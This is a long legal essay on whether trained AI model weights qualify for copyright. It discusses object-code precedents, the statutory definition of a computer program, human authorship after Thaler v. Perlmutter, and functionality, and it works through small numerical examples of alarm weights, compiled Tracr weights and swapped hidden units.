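Justice Hugessen agreed with the Australian majority that a literary work had to be in print or writing, which a chip does not contain. But he held that the right to reproduce a work includes the right to make the means of reproducing it. The Canadian statute treated printing plates this way, and a computer could use the chip to display or print the program in hexadecimal. He thought that even if he was wrong about this, anyone who sold such a chip implicitly authorised the buyer to reproduce the program.

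Justice MacGuigan explained why the Federal Court of Appeal departed from *Computer Edge*. The parties in that Australian case had argued on the basis that the object program was a series of electrical impulses. He thought the fair comparison was between the written program and the chip at rest, because Apple had registered programs that were not running and the defendants also sold their chips at rest. Under an electron microscope, the pattern of circuits could be read as the program's code. He also noted that Canada's statute followed the British Act of 1911, with one comprehensive right, while Australia's followed the more fragmented Act of 1956.

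In *Comment on Apple Computer v. Mackintosh Computers*, Mann found the Australian ruling more consistent than the Canadian trial decision with earlier cases on "literary work", "translation" and "reproduction". Two of the three Canadian appeal judges also thought the trial judge had applied "translation" too broadly. Justice Hugessen limited the word to turning one human language into another. Justice Mahoney reasoned that copyright protects an author's expression, not the sense behind it, and that a coded version keeps the original expression. Both relied on reproduction instead. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed a further appeal in 1990, also treating the chip as a reproduction of the written program.

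Canadian courts thus gave Apple's object code full protection without deciding that it was a work in its own right. Their reasoning depends on tracing the chip's contents back to something a programmer wrote. This was possible in Apple's case even though the original writing no longer existed. Chief Justice Gibbs had noted in *Computer Edge* that people could reconstruct the three-letter abbreviations for the instructions, but not the programmers' comments or their labels for parts of the program. A weights file can be printed just as easily, but the printout is only the same list of weights, with no earlier text to compare it to.

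### Samuelson's change of mind

Some critics thought copyright was wrong for object code, whether in its own right or as a copy of its source code. In *CONTU Revisited* (1984), the law professor Pamela Samuelson argued against copyright for programs in machine-readable form. She said that copyright traditionally covered works that convey information to people or have an appearance to display, whereas a machine-readable program does the work of a machine. She was also concerned that a company could sell object code with full copyright protection while keeping the readable source code secret.

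Samuelson has since changed her mind about the remedy. According to *Panel 5* (Tushnet 2026), notes from a Berkeley symposium on the 1976 Copyright Act, she said she had been wrong to favour a special right for software, because copyright had done a very good job and had provided an international standard that brought some stability. Courts began with very broad protection, she said, and corrected it six years later, when the Second Circuit returned to *Baker v. Selden* to keep functional elements out of copyright. Asked whether courts would do the same today, she replied that software had more or less received its own special right within copyright.

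Her later view is good evidence that copyright for software has worked in practice, even though the courts never settled what object code is. A developer could argue that courts should likewise protect weights first and adjust the rules later. But the judges who adjusted the rules for software usually had source code written by people. Separating the programmer's choices from what the task required is much easier in such code than in a list of numbers produced by training.

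### The rule of doubt

An applicant who registers a program with the Copyright Office normally deposits portions of the source code so that an examiner can check it for authorship. If the applicant deposits only object code, the Office can register the program under the rule of doubt, as it did for eleven of Apple's programs. When it does, it warns that it has not determined whether the deposit contains copyrightable authorship.

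The owner of an American work generally has to apply for registration before suing for infringement, and a prompt registration normally counts as evidence that the copyright is valid. A registration under the rule of doubt is much weaker evidence, because the Office has not decided the main issue. An owner of ordinary software can usually remove the doubt by producing the source code.

A developer that tried to register a weights file could not remove the doubt in the same way, because depositing the training code would show an examiner only how a computer had arrived at the numbers. An examiner of object code suspects that a person wrote the program but can't read it well enough to check, whereas an examiner of weights would know that an automated process had set the values. Since the Office requires human authorship, it might refuse registration outright.

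The Office's policy on AI-generated material could also complicate the registration of weights. Applicants have to identify such material and disclaim authorship of it. At the Berkeley symposium, according to *Panel 5*, the law professor Clark Asay called this unworkable for software, while another participant, Brauneis, replied that the form does not require applicants to say which lines AI wrote. Weights are not AI-generated in quite the same sense, since they are part of the system that generates the material. But if the Office asked for a similar disclaimer, a developer that disclaimed every number set by training would have little left to register except the arrangement of the file.

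## Are model weights a computer program in the legal sense?

A developer that claims copyright in its weights would probably call them a computer program, because US courts have protected programs in machine-readable form since *Williams* and *Franklin*. In 1980 Congress defined a program as a "set of statements or instructions" for use "directly or indirectly in a computer" to "bring about a certain result". It is fairly clear that weights are used in a computer to bring about a result, but much less clear that they are statements or instructions.

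Classifying weights as a computer program has some practical effect because Section 117, the exception for running and backing up a copy, applies only to computer programs. If weights were protected as some other kind of work, the owner of a copy could not rely on that section to load the file.

### Use in a computer and a certain result

A computer uses a weights file through inference software, so the use is at least indirect, as it is for source code. This part of the definition excludes very little, since a digital photograph would also satisfy it.

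If "a certain result" meant a predictable result, model weights might not qualify as a program, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. But a language model's weights give essentially the same probabilities for the next word for the same preceding text. The variety mostly comes from the inference software, which picks a word at random according to those probabilities. The arcade game in *Williams* also played out differently each time, and the Third Circuit still protected its program.

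Like a general-purpose model, Applesoft had no single task. It translated whatever BASIC program the user typed. White (2025), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a doctoral thesis on copyright and several types of trained model, takes "certain result" to mean a result defined in advance, and considers it enough that training leads to a "broadly pre-defined" result.

### One program, three alarms

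A small example shows why people might call weights instructions. A program receives readings from two sensors. The door reading is 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut, and the movement reading is 1 if something is moving in the room and 0 if not. The program multiplies each reading by a weight, adds a third number called a bias, and sounds an alarm if the total is above zero:

`alarm = (w1 * door + w2 * movement + b) > 0`

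The numbers `w1`, `w2` and `b` are in a separate file. Here are three such files and what the program does with each:

| File | w1, w2, b | Neither | Door open only | Movement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, −1.5 | silent | silent | silent | alarm |
| B | 1, 1, −0.5 | silent | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| C | 1, −1, −0.5 | silent | alarm | silent | silent |

With file A, an open door and movement together give 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the alarm sounds, but either one alone gives −0.5 and the alarm stays silent. File B differs from file A in one number and makes the alarm sound for either one alone. File C turns the burglar alarm into a reminder that someone has gone out and left the door open.

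The code is the same in all three cases. A programmer who wrote the alarms by hand would need a different statement for each, such as "if the door is open and something is moving" for the first and "if the door is open or something is moving" for the second. Here, the numbers take the place of "and" and "or". Likewise, two language models with the same architecture can run on identical inference software, and their weights then account for nearly all the difference in what they do.

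### Instructions or data

The case against calling the weights instructions is that the program could replace the arithmetic with a list of the four answers for file A (silent, silent, silent, alarm) and look up the one that matches the sensors. The list would produce the same behaviour as the weights, but most programmers would call it data. A payroll program also gives different results when someone loads next year's tax rates, but few people would call a table of tax rates a program.

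Applesoft read BASIC programs, and those were certainly programs, so being read by another program isn't enough to make weights data. Weights differ from BASIC programs in how they affect the program that reads them. "GO TO 40" determines which step Applesoft carries out next, while the alarm code multiplies, adds and compares in the same order whatever numbers it receives. Programmers would call the weights operands, the values on which an operation works. The distinction is less clear in some large models, known as mixture-of-experts models, in which certain weights help determine which parts of the network process each word.

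Ordinary object code also contains operands. The five bytes that added 2 and 3 on the Apple II's processor included one byte for each number, and in a longer program copyright would cover such bytes along with everything else. But a file containing only the 2 and the 3 would not be a program. A weights file looks more like that file, because the instructions to multiply and add are stored elsewhere.

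A developer could reply that the statute covers "statements" as well as instructions, and that programmers call a line such as `w1 = 1` an assignment statement. If someone pasted three of these lines into the alarm program, the numbers would be part of its source code, and the alarm would behave as before. It would be odd for the numbers' legal status to depend on which file they were in. However, the same argument would make the tax rates part of a program, so it mainly shows that the boundary between program and data is partly a matter of convenience.

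The type of model also matters. Training can produce a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. A tree that behaved like file A would check whether the door is open, stay silent if it isn't, and otherwise check whether anything is moving. Nearly anyone would accept that as a set of instructions, even though an automated process produced it. It would be strange if the tree were a program and file A were not, since they behave the same way. But the answer still seems to depend on how broadly a court reads "instructions".

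Several commentators call weights instructions, but mostly while arguing against protecting them. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a blog post, describes each weight as "a simple instruction" that can be expressed only as a number, and argues that the merger rule is therefore an obstacle to copyright. Henderson and Lemley's footnote about a "series of instructions" also calls weights the "procedure" behind a model's functions, and section 102(b) excludes procedures from copyright.

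In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) compares the source code of a toy model with a printout of its weights. He writes that anyone with basic Python could follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not say what the weights meant. He considers whether weights might be more like scientific data, such as the raw output of a seismograph, but concludes that they are mainly used as "part of the instructions" that make a machine act. He treats this as a reason to deny them protection as speech. In copyright it would help the developer, because *Franklin* had already rejected the idea that a program must communicate with people to be protected.

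### The weights alone or the whole model

Rozenshtein's word "part" suggests that applying the definition to the weights and the software together could avoid the problem. White takes this approach, noting that the US definition does not specify who or what must supply the instructions, so it does not rule out a program that training data helped to shape. He concludes that a trained model, which combines code that people wrote with values that came from the data, is a computer program.

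White also suggests that the training data might count as instructions, since one dictionary meaning of "instruct" is to give information. This reading is too broad, because every file that a computer reads gives it information, and the definition would no longer distinguish programs from other files. His conclusion about the whole model does not depend on this argument, because the human-written software contains instructions in the ordinary sense.

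A Japanese court took a similar approach in a 2003 case about railway design software. According to White, the Tokyo District Court had to consider whether numerical values could by themselves be a program under Japan's statutory definition. The court avoided the question by holding that the values met the definition in combination with the human-written code.

That approach works when someone copies everything, but it is less useful against someone who takes only the weights. As the Wolters Kluwer post on databases points out, the weights will run with other software if the architecture is the same. The copier would then not have copied the only part that was clearly a program.

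The developer may also own little of the human-written part. White describes a decision tree that sorts medical images into benign and malignant growths. Seven lines of Python are enough to train and test it, and each line mainly calls on code in scikit-learn, a free software library. He thinks the library's vocabulary and syntax determine those lines so completely that they contain no original expression. A simple neural network in PyTorch, also a free library, takes more code but raises the same problem. A leading AI company writes far more of its own software than these small models need, but its copyright in that software would not automatically extend to the weights, which are a separate file of numbers.

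### The British ruling on neural networks

A court has ruled on whether a neural network is a computer program, although in a patent case. Emotional Perception AI wanted a UK patent for a system that recommends music and other files according to the emotional response they produce. European patent law excludes computer programs "as such", so the company had a reason to argue that its network was not a program.

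The lower courts disagreed about whether a trained network's weights are a computer program. CMS's *Emotional perception reaches the top* explains that the High Court distinguished the program used in training from the trained network, which the court said applied its weights without relying on instructions. The Court of Appeal reversed, holding that the weights and biases were a set of instructions.

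In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court agreed that a neural network is a program, which it defined as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. The company still won its appeal, because the network needed some kind of hardware to run, and using hardware was enough to take the invention outside patent law's exclusion for computer programs. The court sent the case back to the patent office to consider the remaining requirements.

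Two points in the ruling would appeal to a developer who wanted copyright. IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), a summary of the judgment, reports that a network remains a program even if a manufacturer freezes its weights into a physical circuit. The court also saw no justification for a legal distinction between instructions created by a computer and by a human. Its definition of a program is close to the American one, so a US court could find the reasoning persuasive, though it would not have to follow it.

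But the ruling concerned the whole network. D Young & Co describe the instructions as the network's layout, activation functions (the rules that turn each sum into an output), weights and biases together. In the alarm, that would include both the one line of code and the three numbers. It also made sense for the court to ignore where the instructions came from, because the patent exclusion covers programs whoever or whatever wrote them, but their origin does matter in copyright law.

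### A literary work made of numbers

If weights are not a program, a developer could still argue that they are another kind of literary work, since the US definition of literary works includes works expressed in numbers. White cites two appeals court decisions that gave numbers copyright protection. In *CCC v. Maclean Hunter* (1994), the Second Circuit held that a publisher's car valuations were original because they were predictions based on many considerations and on professional judgement. In *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), the Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion about a guide's prices for collectible coins.

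The price guides somewhat resemble weights, which also come from a large amount of information and help make predictions. But someone at the publisher had to decide what a car was worth, whereas nobody at an AI company decides that a particular weight should be 0.1. If a formula had worked out every value without anyone's judgement, the guides would have been a closer comparison, but the publisher would have had a much weaker case. European law is no more favourable. White notes that the EU's Court of Justice has said that figures considered in isolation are not an author's intellectual creation.

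### A compilation of numbers or of training data

US copyright also protects compilations, such as anthologies and some databases, if someone has selected or arranged the contents in an original way. The author does not need to have created the contents. Donald Wenskay, an early commentator on neural networks, suggested in 1990 that weights could qualify as a compilation.

White doubts that weights are a compilation, partly because the statute refers to "preexisting materials", and a neural network's weights do not exist until training calculates them. This objection is disputable because the statute also lists "data" as an alternative, although the 1976 House report describes a compilation as an arrangement of previously existing material. White's other objection is harder to answer. The software normally saves the weights automatically, in a format that other software can read, so no person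 selects or arranges them.

Other types of model fit the idea of a compilation better. A support vector machine sorts items into groups by drawing a boundary between them and keeps the training examples that best define the boundary. White accepts that these examples arguably existed beforehand. A nearest-neighbour model stores its training data unchanged and compares each new item with the stored ones, so its file is a collection of data. If a person had chosen the stored examples with some creativity, the compilation argument could succeed. In a support vector machine, however, an algorithm chooses which examples to keep.

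A developer of a neural network might instead claim that the weights encode its training dataset, and that the dataset is the compilation. Henderson and Lemley think this claim would be hard to win. AI companies generally don't own the material they train on, so they could claim only the selection. Many begin with Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and use automated filters to remove poor-quality text. In Henderson and Lemley's view, taking "everything available for scraping on the internet" is not a creative selection, and any copyright would cover only deliberate, individual decisions about what to filter out, not the data themselves.

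Even a creative selection might leave little trace in the model. Henderson and Lemley point out that one training example can strongly affect a model while another has almost no effect, and that a model can lose what it learned from earlier examples as it trains on later ones. The model would count as an adaptation of the dataset only if it were substantially similar to it, which Henderson and Lemley expect to be rare. For instance, a carefully chosen collection of 10,000 poems might improve a model's rhymes without the selection being recognisable in the weights.

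Henderson and Lemley also consider a company that writes its own training texts and makes the model memorise them. The company could then describe the weights as a compressed copy of works it owns. They find this technically dubious and doubt that a company would argue it in court. Even if the claim succeeded, it would protect only the memorised texts, which are probably not what makes the model valuable.

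### A program without an author

EU law has no statutory definition of a computer program. According to White, the European Commission said in its 1988 proposal that a program is a set of instructions that makes a computer perform its function, but advised against defining the term in the law because the definition could become outdated. A European court would therefore have more freedom than an American one to treat a trained model as a program.

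Gonzalez Otero (2021) tested models against EU copyright law in *Machine Learning Models Under the Copyright Microscope* and summarised the results in Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie*. She first considered models as computer programs and found that a model might well be one in the copyright sense, but that copyright would protect it only if someone had a valid claim to be its author. Even then, protection would cover only the specific arrangement of the algorithms in the model. Others could still freely use the model's functions, which she considered its most valuable part.

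She then considered the model as an independent work. The developer might point to original choices in the training procedure, as a programmer might point to original choices in a data format. But she found it difficult to identify the model itself as a work, because it follows a programmer's instructions and also improves itself in ways that go beyond them.

Slowinski (2021), in *Rethinking Software Protection*, starts from the premise that the core of any AI application is some kind of software. Hao-Yun Chen's chapter in the same book asks whether the usual reasons for protecting software still hold for "Software 2.0", programs in which data, instead of a programmer, determines crucial values. According to the Wolters Kluwer post on databases, Chen, Slowinski and Gonzalez Otero reject copyright in models, although the post's author thinks the EU's separate database right might cover weights.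 Henderson and Lemley cite all three to support their view that weights are usually unprotectable.

Gonzalez Otero's first result also applies to American law, because section 102(a) requires authorship for every kind of work. A developer who convinced a court that its weights were a program would still have to show who authored them.

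## Does anyone count as the author of trained weights?

Under US law, an employer counts as the author of what its employees create as part of their jobs, and Apple presumably owned the copyright in Huston's program on that basis. But this rule applies only if an employee has created a work of authorship. For weights, the candidates are the people who wrote the training code, gathered the data and supervised the training, but none of them chose the numbers in the file.

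### The human authorship rule

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register the copyright in a picture it had produced, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and told the Copyright Office that the machine had made the picture autonomously. The Office refused. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author.

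The Act does not define "author", so the court inferred the meaning from its other provisions. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, a transfer needs a signature, and joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. A machine has no lifespan in this sense, no signature and no intentions. The court conceded that a human author might also lack some of the usual attributes, as when married women in the nineteenth century could write copyrightable works but the law barred them from owning the copyrights. But it concluded that the provisions as a whole made sense only if authors were human. The court also quoted CONTU's 1978 view that a computer is an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter.

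On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Court gave no reasons. The ruling therefore stands without the Court's endorsement.

Under *Thaler*, a developer would lose if it named its training algorithm as the author, but a sensible developer would name its engineers. Thaler himself eventually argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The D.C. Circuit would not consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. An AI developer needs this argument, which remains open.

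The court also said that the author of a work made with AI must be the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI. A developer could quote this, since developers often write and run the training software. But the court was only explaining that people can use AI and still be authors. It did not decide how much a person must contribute, and said that disagreements about this did not affect Thaler's case.

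### How much control an author needs

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that copyright does not cover material if a person had too little control over its expressive elements, and that prompts alone do not give enough control with current technology. The report is about the outputs of generative AI, such as pictures and text. It mentions weights only in passing, as the numerical values that make up a model together with its code. But it relies on older cases about authorship in general, which also apply to weights.

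In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the defendant argued that a photograph had no author because a machine had made it. The Supreme Court upheld the copyright because the photographer had posed his subject, arranged the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a charity had the idea for a sculpture and an artist made it. The Supreme Court held that the artist was an author. An appeals court had indicated that the charity's detailed suggestions were not enough to make it a joint author, because they were only ideas.

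The case closest to compiling is *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), which the Third Circuit decided eight years after *Franklin*. Andrien gave a printer a collection of maps and told him how to combine them into one, with matching scales, new lettering for the street names and marks for the diving sites. The printer did the physical work, but the court held that Andrien was the author because his directions were so specific that the map needed only "simple transcription". An author can have someone else produce the final form if doing so is "rote or mechanical transcription".

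An assembler meets this standard easily. Training is just as mechanical, since every step is arithmetic, but it doesn't transcribe anything, because nobody had expressed the weights in any form before the training program calculated them. Under *Andrien*, this lack of prior expression is a bigger problem for a developer than the use of a machine.

Some scholars would accept less control. Samuelson and two other law professors, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the U.S. Copyright Office that someone who instructs an AI system in enough detail should be the author if the output reflects that person's "original conception of the work". The Authors Guild answered that the systems are so unpredictable that a user may struggle to show this. Even the professors' test is hard to meet for weights. An artist may picture an image before generating it, but an engineer has in mind how the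 model should behave, not what the finished weights will be.

Courts could relax the rule in two pending cases. Jason Allen sued after the Copyright Office refused to register "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which he made with the image generator Midjourney. According to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), he was still waiting for a decision in July 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) describes a similar suit that Ankit Sahni filed in California in May. Both cases are about images, but developers could cite them if the courts accepted less direct human control.

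According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for lawyers, no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights by the middle of 2026. The guide describes copyright as unlikely because the numbers come from training rather than from a human author.

British law is more favourable to developers. Under the statute, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it. A developer fits that description fairly well, but would still have to show that the weights were an original literary work. It is unclear how a work can be original in the usual sense if no person created it.

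### Henderson and Lemley's comparison with prompts

The Copyright Office has compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, who decides how to depict what the client asks for. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training equally well, because people intervene only at a high level, by changing the data or the methods, and the algorithm sets the values of the weights.

Henderson and Lemley give the example of a model that researchers train to express a particular political viewpoint. The researchers collect texts with that viewpoint and update the weights until the model is more likely to write that way. Henderson and Lemley consider this at least as abstract as writing a prompt.

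Henderson and Lemley also address an argument that developers could take from *Franklin*. In many of the cases that narrowed copyright in software, the defendant had copied a functional element, such as an interface, and replaced the rest. Someone who downloads a model copies the entire file, as Franklin copied Apple's programs. Henderson and Lemley answer with their distinction between hand-written programs and trained weights. This reply is sound because copying an entire file infringes copyright only if the file contains somebody's expression.

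### The developer's best case

Trained weights can have an author even though nobody chose the individual numbers; that fact does not by itself rule out authorship. A 12-megapixel colour photograph is a file of 36 million numbers, three for each pixel, and the light and the camera determine all of them. The photographer can still be the author, and hardly any digital photograph would qualify if authorship required control over each number.

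Developers also make many more decisions than someone taking a snapshot. They decide which texts to use and how much weight to give each source. They may pay people to write sample conversations or rank a model's answers, and they write the rules that the training program uses to score its output. They try several runs and keep one. Two companies with similar computers and internet access can produce models that regular users easily tell apart.

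Those decisions are hard to find in the weights. Anyone can see the pose and the lighting in a photograph, because the numbers store a picture that the photographer composed. The one-weight model from earlier shows why weights are different. Suppose its training data contain two examples, an input of 2 with a target of 3 and an input of 1 with a target of 2. No single weight fits both, so training settles near 1.6, where the total squared error is smallest. Without the second example, the weight would have been 1.5.

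The developer's decision to include the second example therefore changed the result. But a single example with an input of 5 and a target of 8 also gives 1.6, as do countless other datasets. Someone with only the number cannot tell which data the developer selected, let alone see anything creative in the selection.

A real model contains far more information, and researchers can sometimes infer what kinds of text it was trained on, but that is not the same as perceiving an author's expression. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit denied copyright to an artist who had designed a large wildflower garden in a Chicago park, choosing the species and where to plant them. It did so partly because most of what visitors saw was the work of nature. The D.C. Circuit has cited *Kelley* for the rule that authors must be human. A developer's choices resemble the artist's, since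 they strongly influence the result but leave its details to another process. The comparison is imperfect because the Seventh Circuit also relied on the garden's constant change, and a saved weights file doesn't change.

A developer might answer that the model's behaviour is equivalent to the picture. People perceive object code with the aid of a machine, and they can perceive weights the same way, by running the model. If employees wrote a long description of the character they wanted and trained the model to match it, users may recognise that character in its answers.

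This is probably the best argument for authorship, but it has two weaknesses. A tendency to be patient or to give short answers is closer to style than to expression, and copyright does not protect style. The answers also depend on what the user asks, and developers usually give up any rights in them. OpenAI's terms, which Henderson and Lemley quote, assign the user all of OpenAI's rights, "if any", in the output. It would be awkward for a company to disclaim the answers and then rely on them as proof that it wrote the weights.

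### Choosing a run and editing the result

Choosing among finished models adds little to a claim of authorship. If a company trains ten models and keeps the one with the highest test score, the choice follows from the score. An employee might instead keep the model whose answers are the most enjoyable to read. But in Allen's case, the government argued in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that picking a favourite from a machine's results does not make an image copyrightable, and the same would apply to models. Photographers also pick one frame out of hundreds, but they authored every frame.

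Editing the weights is a more promising basis for authorship, because the U.S. Copyright Office accepts copyright in creative changes to AI-generated material. But in a typical edit, a person decides what the model should say, such as the name of a new prime minister, and software calculates the new weights. The person has contributed a fact, which copyright doesn't protect.

An engineer who changed weights by hand in an original way would have a better claim to authorship, but only of the changes. Even that could be useful in court, because someone who copies the whole file copies the changes too. The copier could avoid the claim by restoring the edited weights to their old values, if the earlier version was available.

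### Copyright in the training code

Programmers write the training code, so a developer could argue that copyright in the code extends to the weights it produces. Companies that sold ordinary software have made similar claims in court, seeking rights in what their customers made with it.

*Torah Soft v. Drosnin* (2001) concerned a program that searched the Hebrew Bible for words spelled out by letters at regular intervals and displayed the results in a grid. The journalist Michael Drosnin used such grids in his book *The Bible Code*, and the program's owner sued. A federal court in New York ruled against the owner. The court said a program's copyright could cover its output only if the program did "the lion's share of the work", and here the user had to decide what to search for.

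In *Design Data v. Unigate* (2017), the owner of a program for designing steel structures claimed rights in drawings other people had made with it. The Ninth Circuit assumed that such a right could exist, but only if the user's role was so marginal that the output reflected the program's own contents, and the owner had no evidence of that.

*Rearden v. Disney* (2018) dealt with software that turned footage of an actor's face into a three-dimensional animation. The software's owner claimed rights in film characters, including the Beast in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*. The federal court in California accepted that the software did a significant amount of work, but rejected the claim because the actors and directors had contributed too much to the characters. The D.C. Circuit later cited the decision as showing that companies can own copyright in work they make with motion-capture software.

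The test requires that the software do most of the work and that the output reflect the program's contents. Training seems to meet the first requirement better than any of these programs, since the user may only have to start the software and wait. A video game meets the second because it displays pictures that its makers stored in it. Training code, by contrast, contains formulas for measuring errors and adjusting weights, and a company that runs the same code on different text gets different numbers.

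The argument would also give copyright claims to the wrong people. If copyright in training software covered the weights, the programmers who wrote the free PyTorch library could claim a share in a huge number of other companies' models. And if weights were a program whose copyright extended to its output, the developer could claim copyright in everything its chatbot wrote.

### Numbers produced by a system

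Developers can't base a claim of authorship on the skill and money that went into the weights, however much they spent. In *Feist*, the telephone directory case, the Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which hard work alone could earn a copyright.

The Third Circuit itself ruled on numbers produced by a system in *Southco v. Kanebridge* (2004). Southco, a fastener manufacturer, gave its screws part numbers in which different digits stood for features such as thread size. Kanebridge, a competitor, printed those numbers next to its own to show customers which products were equivalent. The full court ruled for Kanebridge in an opinion by then-Judge Alito. It reasoned that Southco may have been creative in devising the system, but the system determined every number. The court also compared part numbers to titles and other short phrases, which copyright does not protect.

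A training algorithm is likewise a system that people design with great ingenuity and that then produces numbers automatically. But a developer chooses the training data and the scoring rules, whereas Southco had no freedom in applying its rules to the size of a screw, which is a fact. *Southco* therefore does not rule out a claim based on the developer's choices, but it makes a claim based on the algorithm's ingenuity difficult. The developer also gains nothing from the fact that training starts from random values and can produce different weights each time, since a random number generator isn't creative in the sense that copyright requires.

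*Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) shows that numbers can fail to qualify for copyright even when people set many of them by hand. Meshwerks made digital wireframe models of Toyota's vehicles for advertising. Its staff measured each vehicle and then spent 80 to 100 hours adjusting the points on a screen. About nine-tenths of the data in a finished model came from this manual work. The Tenth Circuit denied copyright because the models only reproduced the cars as Toyota had designed them. Then-Judge Gorsuch did not object to the digital medium and wrote that it could carry "vivid new expressions", a remark the U.S. Copyright Office quotes in its report.

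Early training of a language model also aims at fidelity, because the model's error falls as its predictions get closer to the text that people wrote. A developer has a stronger claim to authorship where it deliberately moves the model away from its data, for example by giving it an unusual character. Meshwerks would similarly have had a stronger case if it had changed the cars or placed them in a scene.

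### Weights that people write

Weights can be produced without training. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) describes a compiler that turns human-written programs into weights for a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to calculations a transformer can perform.

One simple program reports, at each position in a sequence, what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x. In slightly simplified notation:

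```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The program first marks every x with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and everything before it, and the last line averages their marks. For the sequence a, x, b, x, the results are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

To compile this, Tracr works out what values each variable can have and reserves space for that variable in the lists of numbers passed between the network's layers. It then sets the weights of one layer to calculate the marks, and those of an attention head, a component that gathers information from other positions, to calculate the average. The programmer's three lines and the compiler's rules determine all the weights.

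These weights are to the RASP program what Apple's object code was to its assembly language. A three-line program is probably too short for copyright, but anyone who copied the weights compiled from a long, original RASP program would have copied the program too. *Franklin* would then apply with little difficulty. Weights can therefore have an author. The objection to ordinary weights is about how developers produce them, not about the file format.

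The example has little direct commercial value. Lindner and colleagues designed Tracr for researchers who study how neural networks work internally and want test models they already understand. Developers train chatbots because nobody knows how to write the equivalent program by hand.

Tracr also offers a borderline case. Its compiled models are much larger than necessary, so Lindner and colleagues used training to compress some of them. An algorithm's adjustments produced the compressed weights, though a person wrote the original program. The programmer could borrow Hardy's argument that object code keeps the "pattern" of its source, but would have to show that the compressed model still follows the program's steps, because a model that gives the same answers by another method may contain none of the program's expression.

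People can also type weights directly. The burglar alarm described earlier used 1, 1 and −1.5, but 2, 2 and −3 would work just as well, because doubling every number doesn't change which totals are above zero. A person can choose either set, but that choice is hardly creative. A much larger hand-built network might leave more room for originality.

A weights file can therefore have at least four different origins:

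| Weights | Origin of the numbers | Claim to authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Software translates a program that a person wrote | Strong if the program is original, as with object code |
| Hand-set | A person works out the numbers and types them | Possible for a large network, weak for a few numbers |
| Trained | An algorithm adjusts random numbers to fit the data | Weak, because people influence the numbers without expressing anything in them |
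| Fine-tuned | An algorithm adjusts an existing model on further examples | Weak for the same reason, even if people wrote the examples |

The same inference software could run all four files, and a judge could not tell them apart by looking at the numbers. The company would have to use records such as source code or training logs to prove how it made the file.

Even in fine-tuning, the algorithm calculates the weights. Developers are most tempted to claim authorship here because people may write thousands of the examples themselves, and each example can be a copyrighted text. Suppose someone takes the one-weight model at 1.5 and writes a new example for it, with an input of 2 and a target of 4. With the same learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weight to 1.9. The person wrote the target, but the algorithm calculated the new weight. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model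 has a further problem, because copyright in an adaptation covers only what the adapter added, which here would be the 0.4 increase in the weight.

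## Are model weights too functional for copyright?

A developer that persuaded a court it had authored its weights would still face section 102(b), which excludes methods of operation from copyright. Henderson and Lemley expect weights to fail on this ground as well, because courts have consistently refused to protect purely functional parts of software. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) states more categorically that weights fall outside the law on adaptations because they are "functional, not expressive".

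Apple's programs were functional too, as is nearly all object code. The Third Circuit was willing to protect them if other programs could perform the same function. A neural network passes this test easily, because anyone can rearrange its weights in an enormous number of ways without changing what it does.

### Swapping two hidden units

Most networks have one or more layers of hidden units between the inputs and the output. A hidden unit multiplies each input by an incoming weight and adds up the results. In many networks, the unit then changes a negative total to zero. The next layer multiplies the unit's total by an outgoing weight.

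Suppose a model has two inputs, 2 and 1, and two hidden units. Unit A has incoming weights of 0.5 and 1, so its total is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. Unit B has incoming weights of 2 and −1, so its total is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. The outgoing weights are 3 for A and −1 for B. Here is what happens if the units change places in the file and take their outgoing weights with them:

| File | First unit: incoming, outgoing | Second unit: incoming, outgoing | Output |
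|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 1; 3 | 2, −1; −1 | 3 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Swapped | 2, −1; −1 | 0.5, 1; 3 | −1 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 3 |

Every position in the file now holds a different number, but the output is still 3. The output would also be unchanged for any other inputs, because it is a sum and the order of the terms doesn't matter. (On a real computer, rounding can change the last few digits.) The outgoing weights have to move too. If only the incoming weights changed places, the output would be 3 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 7.

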